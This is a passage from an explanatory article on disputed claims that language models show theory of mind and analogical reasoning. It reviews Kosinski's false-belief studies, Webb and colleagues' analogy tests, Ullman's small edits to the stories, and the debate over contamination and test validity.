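# Language models on altered tests: disputed claims of theory of mind, analogy and causal reasoning

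## Ability claims, standard tests and altered tests

Since late 2022, researchers have given language models tests that psychologists wrote for people. Some have concluded from the scores that the models acquired abilities such as analogical reasoning, causal reasoning and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others believe, want and know. Other researchers then changed test items, in some cases by only a few words, to see whether the models' success carried over to these altered versions. Scores often fell, but researchers still disagree about what a failure on an altered version proves.

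### Language models and "emergent" abilities

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe the steps in *Understanding Large Language Models*. The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. One common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The program turns each token into a list of numbers and adjusts those numbers based on the surrounding text, so "bat" may lose its animal associations if "baseball" came earlier. It then calculates a probability for each possible next token. During training, the model predicts the next token across huge amounts of text, and an automatic procedure improves the predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its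 output. Developers then usually add a second stage, fine-tuning, which trains the model to follow instructions and favour answers that human raters like. The text a user supplies is called the prompt.

No step of this training aims at theory of mind or analogy, so researchers who thought they had found such abilities called them emergent, though they meant different things by the word. For Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their examples include three-digit addition, where OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, stressed that nobody had engineered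 the ability. It would be a by-product of training for something else, as translation had been. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, meant that a model can solve new problems zero-shot, that is, without direct training on problems of that sort. In the debate, these senses merged into roughly "an ability nobody trained for, which appears in larger models".

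The suddenness is disputed. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that it may come from the scoring, because accuracy jumps while the probability that the model gives to the right tokens rises smoothly. The theory-of-mind tests show how scoring could have this effect. In the revised version of his paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski counts a task as solved only if the model answers all 16 of its prompts correctly. If errors were independent, a model that got 90% of single prompts right would solve about 19% of the tasks (0.9 to the power 16), and one that got 99% right would solve about 85%, so a modest gain per prompt would look like a leap. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there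 is no partial credit to lose. This dispute is about how abruptly an ability appears, and it leaves open whether a high score shows the ability at all, which the altered tests are meant to check.

### Why researchers used psychologists' tests

Nobody can observe a theory of mind directly, in a child or in a program. Psychologists can only infer it from behaviour on particular tasks, and they have argued for decades about which tasks support which conclusions. Their tests were also practical to use on language models, because many work as plain text and researchers can compare a model's result with existing scores from six-year-olds or undergraduates.

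The usual test for theory of mind is the false-belief task, a story in which a character's belief differs from the facts, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. The task has two main forms. In the unexpected-contents form, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the question is what someone who reads the label but has never looked inside believes the bag contains. In the unexpected-transfer form, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves it to a box, and the question is where John will look for the cat when he comes back. Both forms require the solver to distinguish the facts from what the character believes.

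In an analogy test, the solver must find a relation in one place and apply it in another. In a letter-string analogy, for example, the solver is told that a b c d becomes a b c e and must say what i j k l becomes. The expected answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices are visual puzzles in which the solver finds similar rules to fill the empty cell of a grid. Webb and colleagues chose them as a template because psychologists regard them as one of the best measures of reasoning about novel problems. In a test of causal reasoning, the solver must say what caused something, or what would change if someone intervened.

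All of these tests depend on assumptions about the test-taker. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out that researchers who infer human abilities from test results rely on background knowledge of how humans typically work, and that there is no reason to assume in advance that this knowledge applies to language models. For example, a language model may have been trained on thousands of published discussions of false-belief tasks, which a five-year-old who passes such a task has not read.

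### Why a pass can mislead, and why a fail can

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion, under given demands. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky. A system can perform well without competence or badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of one student who passes a test by cheating, without the knowledge, and another who has the knowledge but fails because of nerves.

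Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, is the counterpart of cheating in a language model. Published tests are on the internet, where training data largely come from. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites an investigation of seven public datasets in which GPT-4 had learned five well enough to reproduce their statistical make-up. A model can also benefit without having seen an exact copy. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who works on analogy, describes what Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval, where a model fills in an answer from similar questions and their answers. Human testing has a milder form of this problem. Fodor notes that people coached on parts of an IQ test score higher on those parts, and that the test then predicts less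 about how they will do elsewhere.

A solver can also pass a test without using the ability being tested by relying on a shortcut, a feature of the item that gives away the answer. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany in 1904 for tapping out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. He did this even when his trainer was away, and a commission of experts judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been using the questioner's small involuntary expressions to know when to stop. False-belief stories also allow shortcuts. A solver who always names whatever is on the label, or always assumes that the character is wrong, will get the popcorn story right every time.

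Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, imagines a machine that gets 100 easy products right, such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average is above 99%, yet the single failure suggests that it has memorised a table and never learned to multiply. But such a failure can mislead, because most people who can multiply would also fail on 213 × 261 if they had to answer immediately in their heads, though they could solve it with pencil and paper. A language model's closest equivalent to paper is a chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. Each written step gives the model another round of computation, and without them it can't solve some problems that need many steps in sequence.

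The obstacle in such cases is an auxiliary demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, distinguish this from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while putting the same numbers in a story about shopping adds a demand, because the solver must also extract the sum from the story. Grammar tests can also differ in their demands. A tester can ask a model which of two sentences is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and have it reply with 1 or 2, or can check which sentence the model assigns the higher probability. Both methods are meant to test the same knowledge, but the first also requires the model to interpret a question about language and express its answer as a number. In the tests discussed here, the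 likely extra demands include counting, for instance when a puzzle uses a rearranged alphabet, and knowing that someone standing in front of a transparent bag can see what is inside.

Developmental and comparative psychologists try to deal with this by removing the demand and testing again. Firestone describes one case in which the second test suggested a hidden ability and one in which it did not. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When experimenters used a test that required only looking, and showed them objects floating unsupported, the infants stared longer, as if surprised. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but they may lack only the vocal tract for it. Researchers so taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never acquired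 the syntax. This failure was much better evidence of missing competence than the failure to speak.

### Five kinds of altered version

The studies of language models use five main kinds of alteration, each against a different unearned route to a pass.

| Kind of alteration | Example | What it should rule out |
|---|---|---|
| New items of the same form | A freshly written story about a mislabelled bag replaces the published one | Recall of the item together with its answer |
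| Minimal edits that change the right answer | The mislabelled bag is now transparent | A stock answer to anything that looks like the familiar story |
| Counterfactual tasks | 14 + 27 in base nine, which is 42, instead of base ten, which is 41 | A procedure that works only under the usual rule |
| Familiar names removed | "Does smoking cause cancer?" becomes "Does A cause B?", with the necessary facts supplied | Remembered facts about smoking and cancer, in place of reasoning |
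| Irrelevant details added | Tom has 12 pencils and gives away 4; the new version adds that 3 of the 12 are red | Combining whatever numbers appear, without regard to the question |

New items are the mildest of these alterations, and the original claims were already based on them. Kosinski had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write the stories, and Webb and colleagues built grids of digits that follow the rule structure of Raven's matrices. New items rule out verbatim recall but do much less to rule out approximate retrieval, because a new story on an old plan still resembles every earlier story on that plan.

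A minimal edit changes only a few words of a test item. If the right answer stays the same, a change in the model's response shows that it is sensitive to wording. If the right answer changes, a solver that relies on the item's resemblance to the original will get it wrong. True-belief controls are edits of this second kind. They are matched stories in which the character's belief is correct, and they detect models that always answer as if it were false. In one of Kosinski's controls, Sam opens the bag and looks inside before reading the label. In another, a cousin tells her the bag contains popcorn and she believes him. Kosinski also reversed each story, swapping contents and label, to detect a model that merely favors the word "chocolate".

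A counterfactual task changes the rules of a familiar task but requires the same kind of reasoning. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) write a task as a function f_w that maps an input x to an output f_w(x) under a set of background conditions w, called a world. Ordinary tests vary x and hold w at its default, such as base ten, while counterfactual tests keep f and change w. A solver with a general procedure for addition should do about equally well in both worlds if they are about equally hard, which is often debatable. Because a model might also fail simply by not taking in the new rule, Wu and colleagues add a comprehension check, an easy question whose answer depends on that rule. In base nine, for example, they ask which number follows a given one; after 8, it should be 10.

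Hu and Frank point out that familiar content sometimes makes a task easier without giving away the answer, so a drop in scores after familiar names are removed may come partly from the added strangeness. The kinds of alteration also overlap. Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis gave models letter-string puzzles with an alphabet of symbols such as % and &, which both changes the rule of succession and removes the familiar letters. Adding irrelevant details carries a different risk, because test questions rarely include facts for no reason and a solver may mistake a detail such as the red pencils for a hint.

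In psychology, researchers usually respond to an altered test by altering it again. Mitchell recounts a case from infant research. In 2007 experimenters reported that babies who watched scenes of a puppet being helped up a hill and pushed down it then reached for the helper. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When the group changed which scenes included the bouncing, the babies chose the puppet from the scenes that had it. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have obscured what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

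### The models, by date

Babies changed little during that 17-year exchange, from 2007 to 2024, but language models change within months. Ullman compares testing them to the punishment of the Danaides, who in Greek myth must fill a leaking basin. By the time someone has shown that one system lacks an ability, someone is claiming that a new one has it. A result therefore means little without the model and its date. The dates below come from Kosinski's March 2023 abstract and his later papers, except the last, which comes from OpenAI.

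| Date | Model |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3, first version |
| January 2022 | text-davinci-002, an improved GPT-3 |
| November 2022 | text-davinci-003, often called GPT-3.5; ChatGPT appeared at about the same time |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model |
| June 2023 | GPT-4, in the version that Kosinski tested |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model |

Kosinski calls text-davinci-003 "GPT-3.5", while Webb and colleagues call the same model "GPT-3", so their papers can seem to concern different generations of model. Outsiders can no longer test the model themselves. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI announced that text-davinci-003 and related older models would no longer be available from 4 January 2024.

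Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. OpenAI released one such model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one fails. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 are also reasoning models. The original claims and the first altered tests date from 2022 and 2023, so they concern models without this training.

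## The original claims for theory of mind and analogy

Both original claims rest mainly on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Webb and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), posted their preprint on analogy that December. Kosinski, at Stanford University, posted the first of seven versions of his preprint on theory of mind on 4 February 2023. Webb and colleagues published their journal version in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2023, and Kosinski published his in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) in November 2024. By then Kosinski had changed both his test and his main result.

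### The popcorn story and the cat story

Kosinski had reason to look for theory of mind in a program trained on text, because text often describes people who believe different things. To understand a sentence like "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader has to keep these beliefs separate from each other and from the facts. A model that could do this would predict such text better. Kosinski went further in PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), where he called language models "in essence, models of the human mind", because human writing reflects reasoning, personality and emotion as well as grammar. This makes it plausible that training would favour a theory of mind, but it would also favour any simpler method that predicts the same words, so a test is still needed.

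In both the popcorn story and the cat story, Kosinski states explicitly what the main character does not know. Sam reads the "chocolate" label on a bag of popcorn, but has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. While John is at school, Mark moves John's cat from the basket to the box, and John comes back not knowing what happened.

Kosinski gave GPT-3.5 (his name for text-davinci-003) each story followed by an unfinished sentence, and recorded the probability of each candidate for the next word. He reset the model before every new sentence so that its earlier answers could not influence later ones.

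| Story | Unfinished sentence | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | (Sam has opened the bag.) "She can clearly see that it is full of" | popcorn 100%, chocolate 0% |
| Popcorn | "She believes that the bag is full of" | popcorn 0%, chocolate 99% |
| Popcorn | "She is delighted that she has found this bag. She loves eating" | popcorn 14%, chocolate 82% |
| Cat | "The cat jumps out of the" | box 100%, basket 0% |
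| Cat | "John thinks that the cat is in the" | box 0%, basket 98% |
| Cat | "When John comes back home, he will look for the cat in the" | box 0%, basket 98% |

Kosinski included the sentence about what Sam loves eating because the word "believes" can be a hint, since a story seldom mentions that someone believes something unless the belief is wrong. Without that word, the model still preferred the right answer, though less strongly. The text it generated after the first word also fitted the story. For example, after "full of chocolate", it wrote that Sam was mistaken and should have looked inside the bag.

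Kosinski then gave the model the stories one sentence at a time. After the first sentence, about the popcorn, the model predicted that Sam would know what was in the bag. Once the story had mentioned the label and Sam's unfamiliarity with the bag, the probabilities of "popcorn" and "chocolate" were both about 50%. "Chocolate" rose to about 80% when the story said she could not see inside, and fell to almost zero after she opened the bag. For the cat story, he added a scene in which Mark moves the cat while John is watching. The probability that John would look in the basket dropped from 80% to 10%, so the model was not simply naming the place where John had last put the cat.

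Kosinski also shuffled the words of each story into 10,000 random orders, to test whether GPT-3.5 could get the answers from the words regardless of their order. It got all three sentences right for 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories, while guessing between two words would give 12.5%. This rules out word counts as the explanation, but little else, because shuffling destroys the plot along with the grammar. A model that had only learned how such stories usually end would also fail on the shuffled versions.

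### From nine-year-olds to six-year-olds

Research assistants wrote 20 stories of each type for the full test. In the February 2023 version of the paper, each story was paired with a reversed one, and both had three unfinished sentences. A model had to complete all six sentences correctly to solve the task. Models with up to 6.7 billion parameters solved almost none of the tasks, and the first version of the largest GPT-3 model solved about 30%. GPT-3.5 solved all 20 cat-type tasks and 17 of the 20 popcorn-type tasks, which Kosinski put at the level of nine-year-old children. Later versions of the paper gave different figures.

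| Version | Prompts per task | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 (GPT-3.5) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 6 | 70%, age seven | 93%, age nine | not yet released |
| March 2023 | 6 | 70%, age six | 90%, age seven | 95%, above age seven |
| November 2024 (*PNAS*) | 16 | 5% | 20%, below age three | 75%, age six |

The ages nine and six thus describe different models, and stricter scoring explains only part of the difference. The age given for GPT-3.5 had already dropped from nine to seven in March 2023, with almost the same score on the same kind of test, because the figures for children had changed. A score of 43% corresponded to five-year-olds in February, based on a 2012 study by Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter, but to children of three and a half in March. For the *PNAS* version, Kosinski took the ages from a meta-analysis of 178 studies.

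Kosinski later revised the stories at the reviewers' suggestion, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60%. In the revised cat story, both men close the containers, and John comes home wanting to play with the cat. Kosinski also removed the sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened, so the solver has to infer this.

Kosinski then added the true-belief controls, and GPT-3.5's score fell from 60% to 20%. In the controls for the cat story, John watches the move, or Mark phones to tell him about it, or Mark only plays with the cat and puts it back in the basket. GPT-4 gave the right word a probability of about 100% in all three. Kosinski treats the drop in the older models' scores as a sign that the controls worked. But part of the drop arose because a model had to answer every prompt in a task correctly, and the controls raised the number of prompts from four to 16. If GPT-3.5 had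 made errors independently and equally often on both kinds of story, a pass rate of 60% on four prompts would have become about 13% on 16 (0.6 to the power 4). It scored 20%, so the drop alone does not show that the controls were harder for it.

GPT-4's score fell from 95% to 75% with both changes, although the first figure comes from the March 2023 model and the second from the June model. GPT-4 solved 90% of the popcorn-type tasks and 60% of the cat-type tasks. Across the 11 models, scores on the two types correlated at 0.98, which Kosinski takes as a sign that a single ability underlies both. The correlation is weak evidence, since most of the models scored at or near zero on all the tasks and any general improvement in the newest ones would produce it.

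The comparison with six-year-olds is also rough, and probably unfair to GPT-4. The children in the meta-analysis took ordinary false-belief tasks, and their figure is an average, while GPT-4 got no credit for a task if it missed any of its 16 prompts. Comparing published ages without the scoring behind them can be misleading. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 at the level of a nine-year-old and GPT-4 at the level of a child of six or seven.

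### Kosinski's dilemma

In February 2023 Kosinski suggested that either something like theory of mind had emerged in the models, or they had found patterns in language that solve the tasks without it. He called the second possibility "quite extraordinary", since the psychologists who designed the tasks had apparently never noticed such patterns. If a program can pass by using them, perhaps children can too, and decades of research would need another look. Ullman describes the dilemma as a choice between accepting the tests and granting the models a theory of mind, or denying it to the models and giving up confidence in the tests. He attributes the first position to Kosinski. Ullman himself rejects the choice, arguing that a test can be valid for people and still be suspect for a machine that probably works differently. In support, he made small edits to the two stories, and GPT-3.5 got the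 edited versions wrong.

Kosinski is more cautious in the *PNAS* version. He thinks models probably got some answers right by recalling the endings of similar stories, and some by luck or superficial patterns. He cites the controls and the reversed copies as evidence that these don't explain every correct answer. A model that remembered a similar story would still have to adapt its ending to each control and reversed copy, which in his view takes something like theory of mind.

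He does not want to exclude all earlier exposure, though. Children seem to acquire theory of mind partly from stories about people with differing beliefs, and he thinks models may acquire it in the same way. This makes contamination harder to define. If models acquire the ability by reading thousands of false-belief stories, the presence of those stories in the training data is not evidence for or against it. The test is then how much a problem can differ from those stories before the model fails.

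In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to *PNAS*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) raise a different doubt, about the claim that nobody had trained the models for this. They argue that the sudden jump in the newer models' performance makes it likely that developers trained them on such tasks. They offer no direct evidence of this, and a jump could have other causes. But they suggest testing whether a model reports false beliefs where there are none, for instance when the container is transparent, as it should if it has learned the pattern of the tasks. They also ask for tasks built on radically different patterns, not just new details.

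Kosinski's last argument is about whether any behaviour could show that a model has theory of mind. The philosopher John Searle imagined an English speaker in a room who answers Chinese messages by following written instructions, without understanding the messages. He concluded that a computer that follows instructions understands nothing either. Kosinski accepts this for a single neuron, but asks the reader to imagine a Chinese speaker's brain in which every neuron is replaced by a tiny room that does exactly the same job. He would credit that brain with understanding Chinese and with theory of mind, although no single room has either. Theory of mind must then arise somewhere between one room and the whole brain, and he leaves the reader to judge whether current models have reached that point. If the argument works, it shows that a network of simple parts can have theory of mind, but it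 leaves open how much 40 short stories can show about whether GPT-4 has it.

### Four kinds of analogy problem

Webb and colleagues used a wider range of tests and compared text-davinci-003, which they call "GPT-3", with students on the same kinds of problem. Their first test was the Digit Matrices, grids of numbers modelled on Raven's puzzles. In an easy one, the rows are 3 5 7, then 1 3 5, then 5 7 and a blank. The numbers rise by two along each row, so the answer is 9. Harder grids have several digits in each cell, with a separate rule for each position, or follow a logical rule. For example, one column may contain every digit found in either of the other two.

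GPT-3 did better than the average of 40 UCLA undergraduates on every type of grid, although some students beat it and one made no mistakes. When both had to produce the answer, GPT-3's odds of being right were 1.88 times the students'. On a problem that half the students solve, that would mean about 65% for GPT-3. Its lead was larger on multiple choice, with odds 6.27 times as high, but the procedures differed, because students picked one of eight answers while the researchers calculated which of the eight GPT-3 gave the highest average probability. GPT-3 and the students also tended to do worse on the same grids, such as those with more distinct rules.

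Letter-string analogies come from work by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell, who used them to test computer models of analogy. In each problem, a string of letters changes in some way, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new string. Webb and colleagues used six kinds of change.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d becomes a b c d e |
| Move the last letter one step forward | a b c d becomes a b c e |
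| Move the first letter one step back | b c d e becomes a c d e |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d e becomes a b c d e |
| Replace a letter that does not belong | a b c w e becomes a b c d e |
| Sort the letters | a d c b e becomes a b c d e |

In the simplest problems, the new string differs from the old one only in its letters. The others involve what the researchers call generalisations. The new string may double every letter (i i j j k k l l), put an x after each one, skip every second letter of the alphabet (i k m o), run backwards, be twice as long, or consist of numbers. The solver then has to adapt the rule to the new string. If a b c d becomes a b c d e, then i k m o should become i k m o q, because each step in this string is two letters long. The hardest problems combine three generalisations.

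The 57 UCLA undergraduates who took this test each solved 28 problems. Overall, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, and most of this lead came from the simplest problems. Each further generalisation roughly halved GPT-3's odds and cut the students' by about a third, so its lead shrank as the problems required more of the flexibility they were designed to test. The same types of problem still tended to be difficult for both, with a correlation of 0.7 across 41 types. GPT-3 could also apply a change in letters to words, as in a problem where a b c becomes a b d and the solver must change "cold cool warm" to "cold cool hot". All of the letter strings used the alphabet in its ordinary order, and critics soon tested shuffled versions.

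The verbal analogies were multiple-choice questions of the form "love is to hate as rich is to what?" Webb and colleagues took them from four existing collections and again treated the option to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability as its answer. GPT-3 equalled or beat the human average on two collections and beat the estimated average of high-school students on a third, which came from the SAT, the American college admission test. It scored slightly lower than people on the fourth and, like them, did worse when the two halves of the analogy were about very different things.

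The students were clearly better at the story analogies, which depended on cause and effect. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses because his arrows have no feathers. The hawk gives him some of hers, and he promises never to shoot at hawks again. The solver then chooses which of two other stories matches it better. In the first, a neighbour attacks a country with badly aimed missiles, the country offers to sell the neighbour computers, and the neighbour promises peace. In the second, the country sells the computers first, in return for a promise of peace, and the neighbour then uses them to guide missiles in an attack. Both contain much the same events as the hunter's story, but only the first has the same causes.

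Of the 54 students, 15 chose correctly every time. GPT-3 did better than chance when the characters resembled those of the original story, such as an eagle in place of the hawk (p = 0.0039). When the characters were as different as hawks and countries, its result was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). With 36 comparisons of each kind, these p-values correspond to about 27 and 24 correct choices, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. In a first trial, GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the similar stories and did better than GPT-3 on the dissimilar ones.

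### Other failures, contamination and the meaning of "emergent"

Webb and colleagues reported other weaknesses of GPT-3. It did worse on letter strings when they left out the opening line, "Let's try to complete the pattern", or wrote the problem as a full sentence, though its scores stayed within the students' range. It also struggled to use an analogy to solve a problem. They gave it a task from a study in which children heard a story about a genie who moves jewels between bottles. The children then had to move gumballs into a bowl out of their reach, using objects such as a walking stick and a cardboard tube. GPT-3 could match the parts of the story to the parts of the problem, but its plans were elaborate and would not have worked. The researchers attribute this to poor physical reasoning rather than poor analogical reasoning, and point out that the children had the real objects in front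 of them.

GPT-3 did better on a well-known problem about a tumour. A doctor has to destroy the tumour with radiation, but a ray strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The intended solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 at first suggested injecting a radioactive source. After the researchers gave it a story about a general who splits up his army and sends it to a fortress along several roads, it gave the intended solution. When they added two irrelevant stories, it went back to suggesting the injection until they told it to consider the earlier stories. People show the same pattern. The trial was informal and consisted of a handful of conversations.

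Webb and colleagues took precautions against contamination for only some of their tests. They invented the Digit Matrices for the study and generated new letter strings, though the letter-string format was decades old. They wrote that they could be sure GPT-3 had never seen problems like the matrices, because nobody had published them. This is true of the format and the exact grids, but number series that rise by two are common in ordinary text. The verbal analogies, the stories and the tumour problem all came from earlier publications, some from 1980, and could have been in the training data. GPT-3 needed the general's story to solve the tumour problem, which is some evidence against simple recall, because a model reciting the published solution should not have needed the story.

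The original model is no longer available, which makes an independent replication more valuable. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*, gave the same materials to Mixtral-8x7B, which anyone can download. For the Digit Matrices, the effects reported in the original study were again statistically significant and in the same direction.

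Webb and colleagues called GPT-3's ability "emergent" but left open whether it solves these problems as people do. They wrote that it might have developed similar mechanisms, or might have enough computing power to handle at once what people have to break into steps. They were sure that it had not learned as people do, because it was trained on far more text than anyone could read, and that text was full of human analogies. They called its analogical ability, to the extent that it matches people's, "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence".

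## Small edits to false-belief stories

In February 2023, the month of Kosinski's first preprint, Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard University, made four small edits to both the popcorn story and the cat story. In nearly all of the edited versions, the person whose belief is being tested should know the truth. Ullman gave them to GPT-3.5, using Kosinski's method of unfinished sentences. He tested no weaker models because he expected them to fail wherever GPT-3.5 did. According to earlier research, young children already understand the facts the edits rely on, such as that people can see into an open container and can learn from what a friend tells them.

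### Four edits to the popcorn story

Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate." The table gives GPT-3.5's probabilities for completions of two unfinished sentences about her. The top row shows Kosinski's unedited story.

| Version | Right answer | "She believes that the bag is full of" | "She loves eating" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | chocolate | popcorn 0%, chocolate 99% | popcorn 14%, chocolate 82% |
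| The bag is transparent | popcorn | popcorn 0%, chocolate 95% | popcorn 58%, chocolate 36% |
| Sam cannot read | anything but chocolate | popcorn 0%, chocolate 98% | popcorn 15%, chocolate 78% |
| A trusted friend has told her | popcorn | popcorn 2%, chocolate 97% | popcorn 13%, chocolate 81% |
| Sam wrote the label herself | popcorn | popcorn 10%, chocolate 87% | popcorn 35%, chocolate 63% |

In the transparent-bag version, Ullman added that the plastic is clear and that you can see what is inside, and he removed the sentence saying that Sam cannot see in. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" for what she believes is in the bag. It gave a higher probability to "popcorn" for what she loves eating, which was its only correct answer out of 16 on the edited stories.

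An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported that answer as wrong too. In a published correction, he traced the mistake to a double space before the words "Sam finds the bag". With the extra space, GPT-3.5 did prefer "chocolate", by 53% to 39%. (The correction prints "chocolate" beside both figures, so the lower one presumably belongs to "popcorn".) The extra space doesn't change the story, so an answer that changes with it is weak evidence for either side. Most of Ullman's other results have much wider margins.

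In the version where Sam cannot read, she can't see into the bag or understand its label, so she has no more reason to expect popcorn than chocolate. Ullman asks only that the model's answer not be chocolate. The prompt ends in "full of", which makes it awkward to express that she has no idea. The model could have continued with "something", but it gave "chocolate" a probability of 98%.

In the third version, a friend tells Sam before she enters the room that the bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label. Sam believes her friend, finds the bag and reads the label. Ullman considers the defence that Sam may have changed her mind or forgotten, but finds it simpler to conclude that small irrelevant changes disrupt the model's performance. The figures suggest a slightly different description: GPT-3.5 hardly reacted to the friend's advice, which is relevant. Its probabilities for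 both sentences are within two percentage points of those for the unedited story, and they are almost as close in the version where Sam cannot read.

In the last version, Sam fills the bag with popcorn herself, closes it, writes a label and sticks it on. She then reads the label, which says that the bag has chocolate in it. Ullman had noticed in several trials that GPT-3.5 strongly tended to repeat the label if the character read it at the end of the story, and he chose this version as an extreme example. The story is odd because it gives no reason for Sam to mislabel her own bag. A reader might suspect a mistake or a trick, but nothing in the story suggests that she has forgotten what she put in.

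### Four edits to the cat story

In the cat story, John puts the cat in the basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to the box. Ullman edited the version that ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away.

| Version | Right answer | "thinks that the cat is in the" | "will look for the cat in the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | basket | box 0%, basket 98% | box 0%, basket 98% |
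| The containers are transparent | box | box 0%, chest 94% | box 2%, chest 90% |
| The cat is on the containers | box | box 0%, basket 97% | box 25%, basket 74% |
| Mark phones to announce the move | box | box 0%, basket 97% | box 3%, basket 94% |
| The question is about Mark | box | box 1%, basket 99% | box 43%, basket 54% |

For the transparent version, Ullman replaced the basket with a glass chest and the box with a clear plastic one, so John should see the cat when he walks in. GPT-3.5 still answered that he would expect the cat to be in the chest. It made the same error when Ullman added that John looks carefully around the room, and when he used ordinary containers but described the cat's tail sticking out of the box.

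Changing "in" to "on" has a similar effect, since a cat on a box is in plain view. The unfinished sentences in this version also say "on". Ullman writes that GPT-3.5 might fail here because of trouble with theory of mind, understanding the scene, handling spatial relations, or some combination of these. He mentions that text-to-image programs also had trouble with words such as "in" and "on".

In the phone-call version, Mark rings John beforehand to say he will move the cat to the box, and John believes him. GPT-3.5 also made mistakes in a variant where John rings Mark and asks him to move the cat, and Mark agrees.

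Ullman thought some of these edits might complicate the stories, so for the last one he mainly changed the question. John and Mark both come back, and the model has to say where Mark will look. Mark moved the cat himself, so this should be at least as easy as the question about John. But a model that had learned from many such stories that people search in the wrong place might give the same answer for anyone. GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99% probability as the place where Mark thinks the cat is, and 54% as the place where he will look.

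All four edits keep some form of the sentence about not knowing what happened, and in some of them it points toward the wrong answer. After the phone call, for instance, John knows what Mark planned to do. In the story about Mark, the sentence says the two men don't know what happened while they were away. This is true, because the cat was already in the box when Mark left, but a hasty reader could take it to mean that Mark doesn't know where the cat is. So the edits partly measure how a model handles conflicting hints.

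Scoring only the likeliest word also hides changes in the probabilities behind it. The probability GPT-3.5 gave to the character looking in the basket fell from 98% to 74% with "on" and to 54% for Mark, though the probability that he "thinks" it is there stayed at 97% or more. GPT-3.5 was responding to something in these edits, but not enough to change its preferred answer.

### The edits applied to all of Kosinski's stories

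Ullman's examples show that GPT-3.5 could fail, but not how often. He mentioned trying other cases but gave no count. He outlined how to produce edits more systematically, by varying what the characters can see, what others tell them and whom the question is about. But he was reluctant to publish a large set because developers could train models on it. A model might then pass new examples because they resemble the published ones, without having learned to reason about minds. In a footnote, he apologised to future researchers because his own paper had probably contributed to this problem.

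Three months later, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, built a larger set of 183 stories, 110 of the popcorn type and 73 of the cat type. They started from Kosinski's 40 false-belief stories and wrote up to four edited versions of each, using Ullman's eight edits as patterns. They also wrote true-belief versions of the popcorn-type stories, in which the label is correct and the other possible content is mentioned elsewhere in the story. For example, Mark looks for one thing and finds a correctly labelled bag of another. One author wrote each story and another checked it. Every story comes with a question about the facts and questions about what the character believes.

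They tested 15 models: four from OpenAI, five from AI21 and six from Google's openly available Flan family. The table shows the results for OpenAI's models and for a method that always gives the most common answer in the set.

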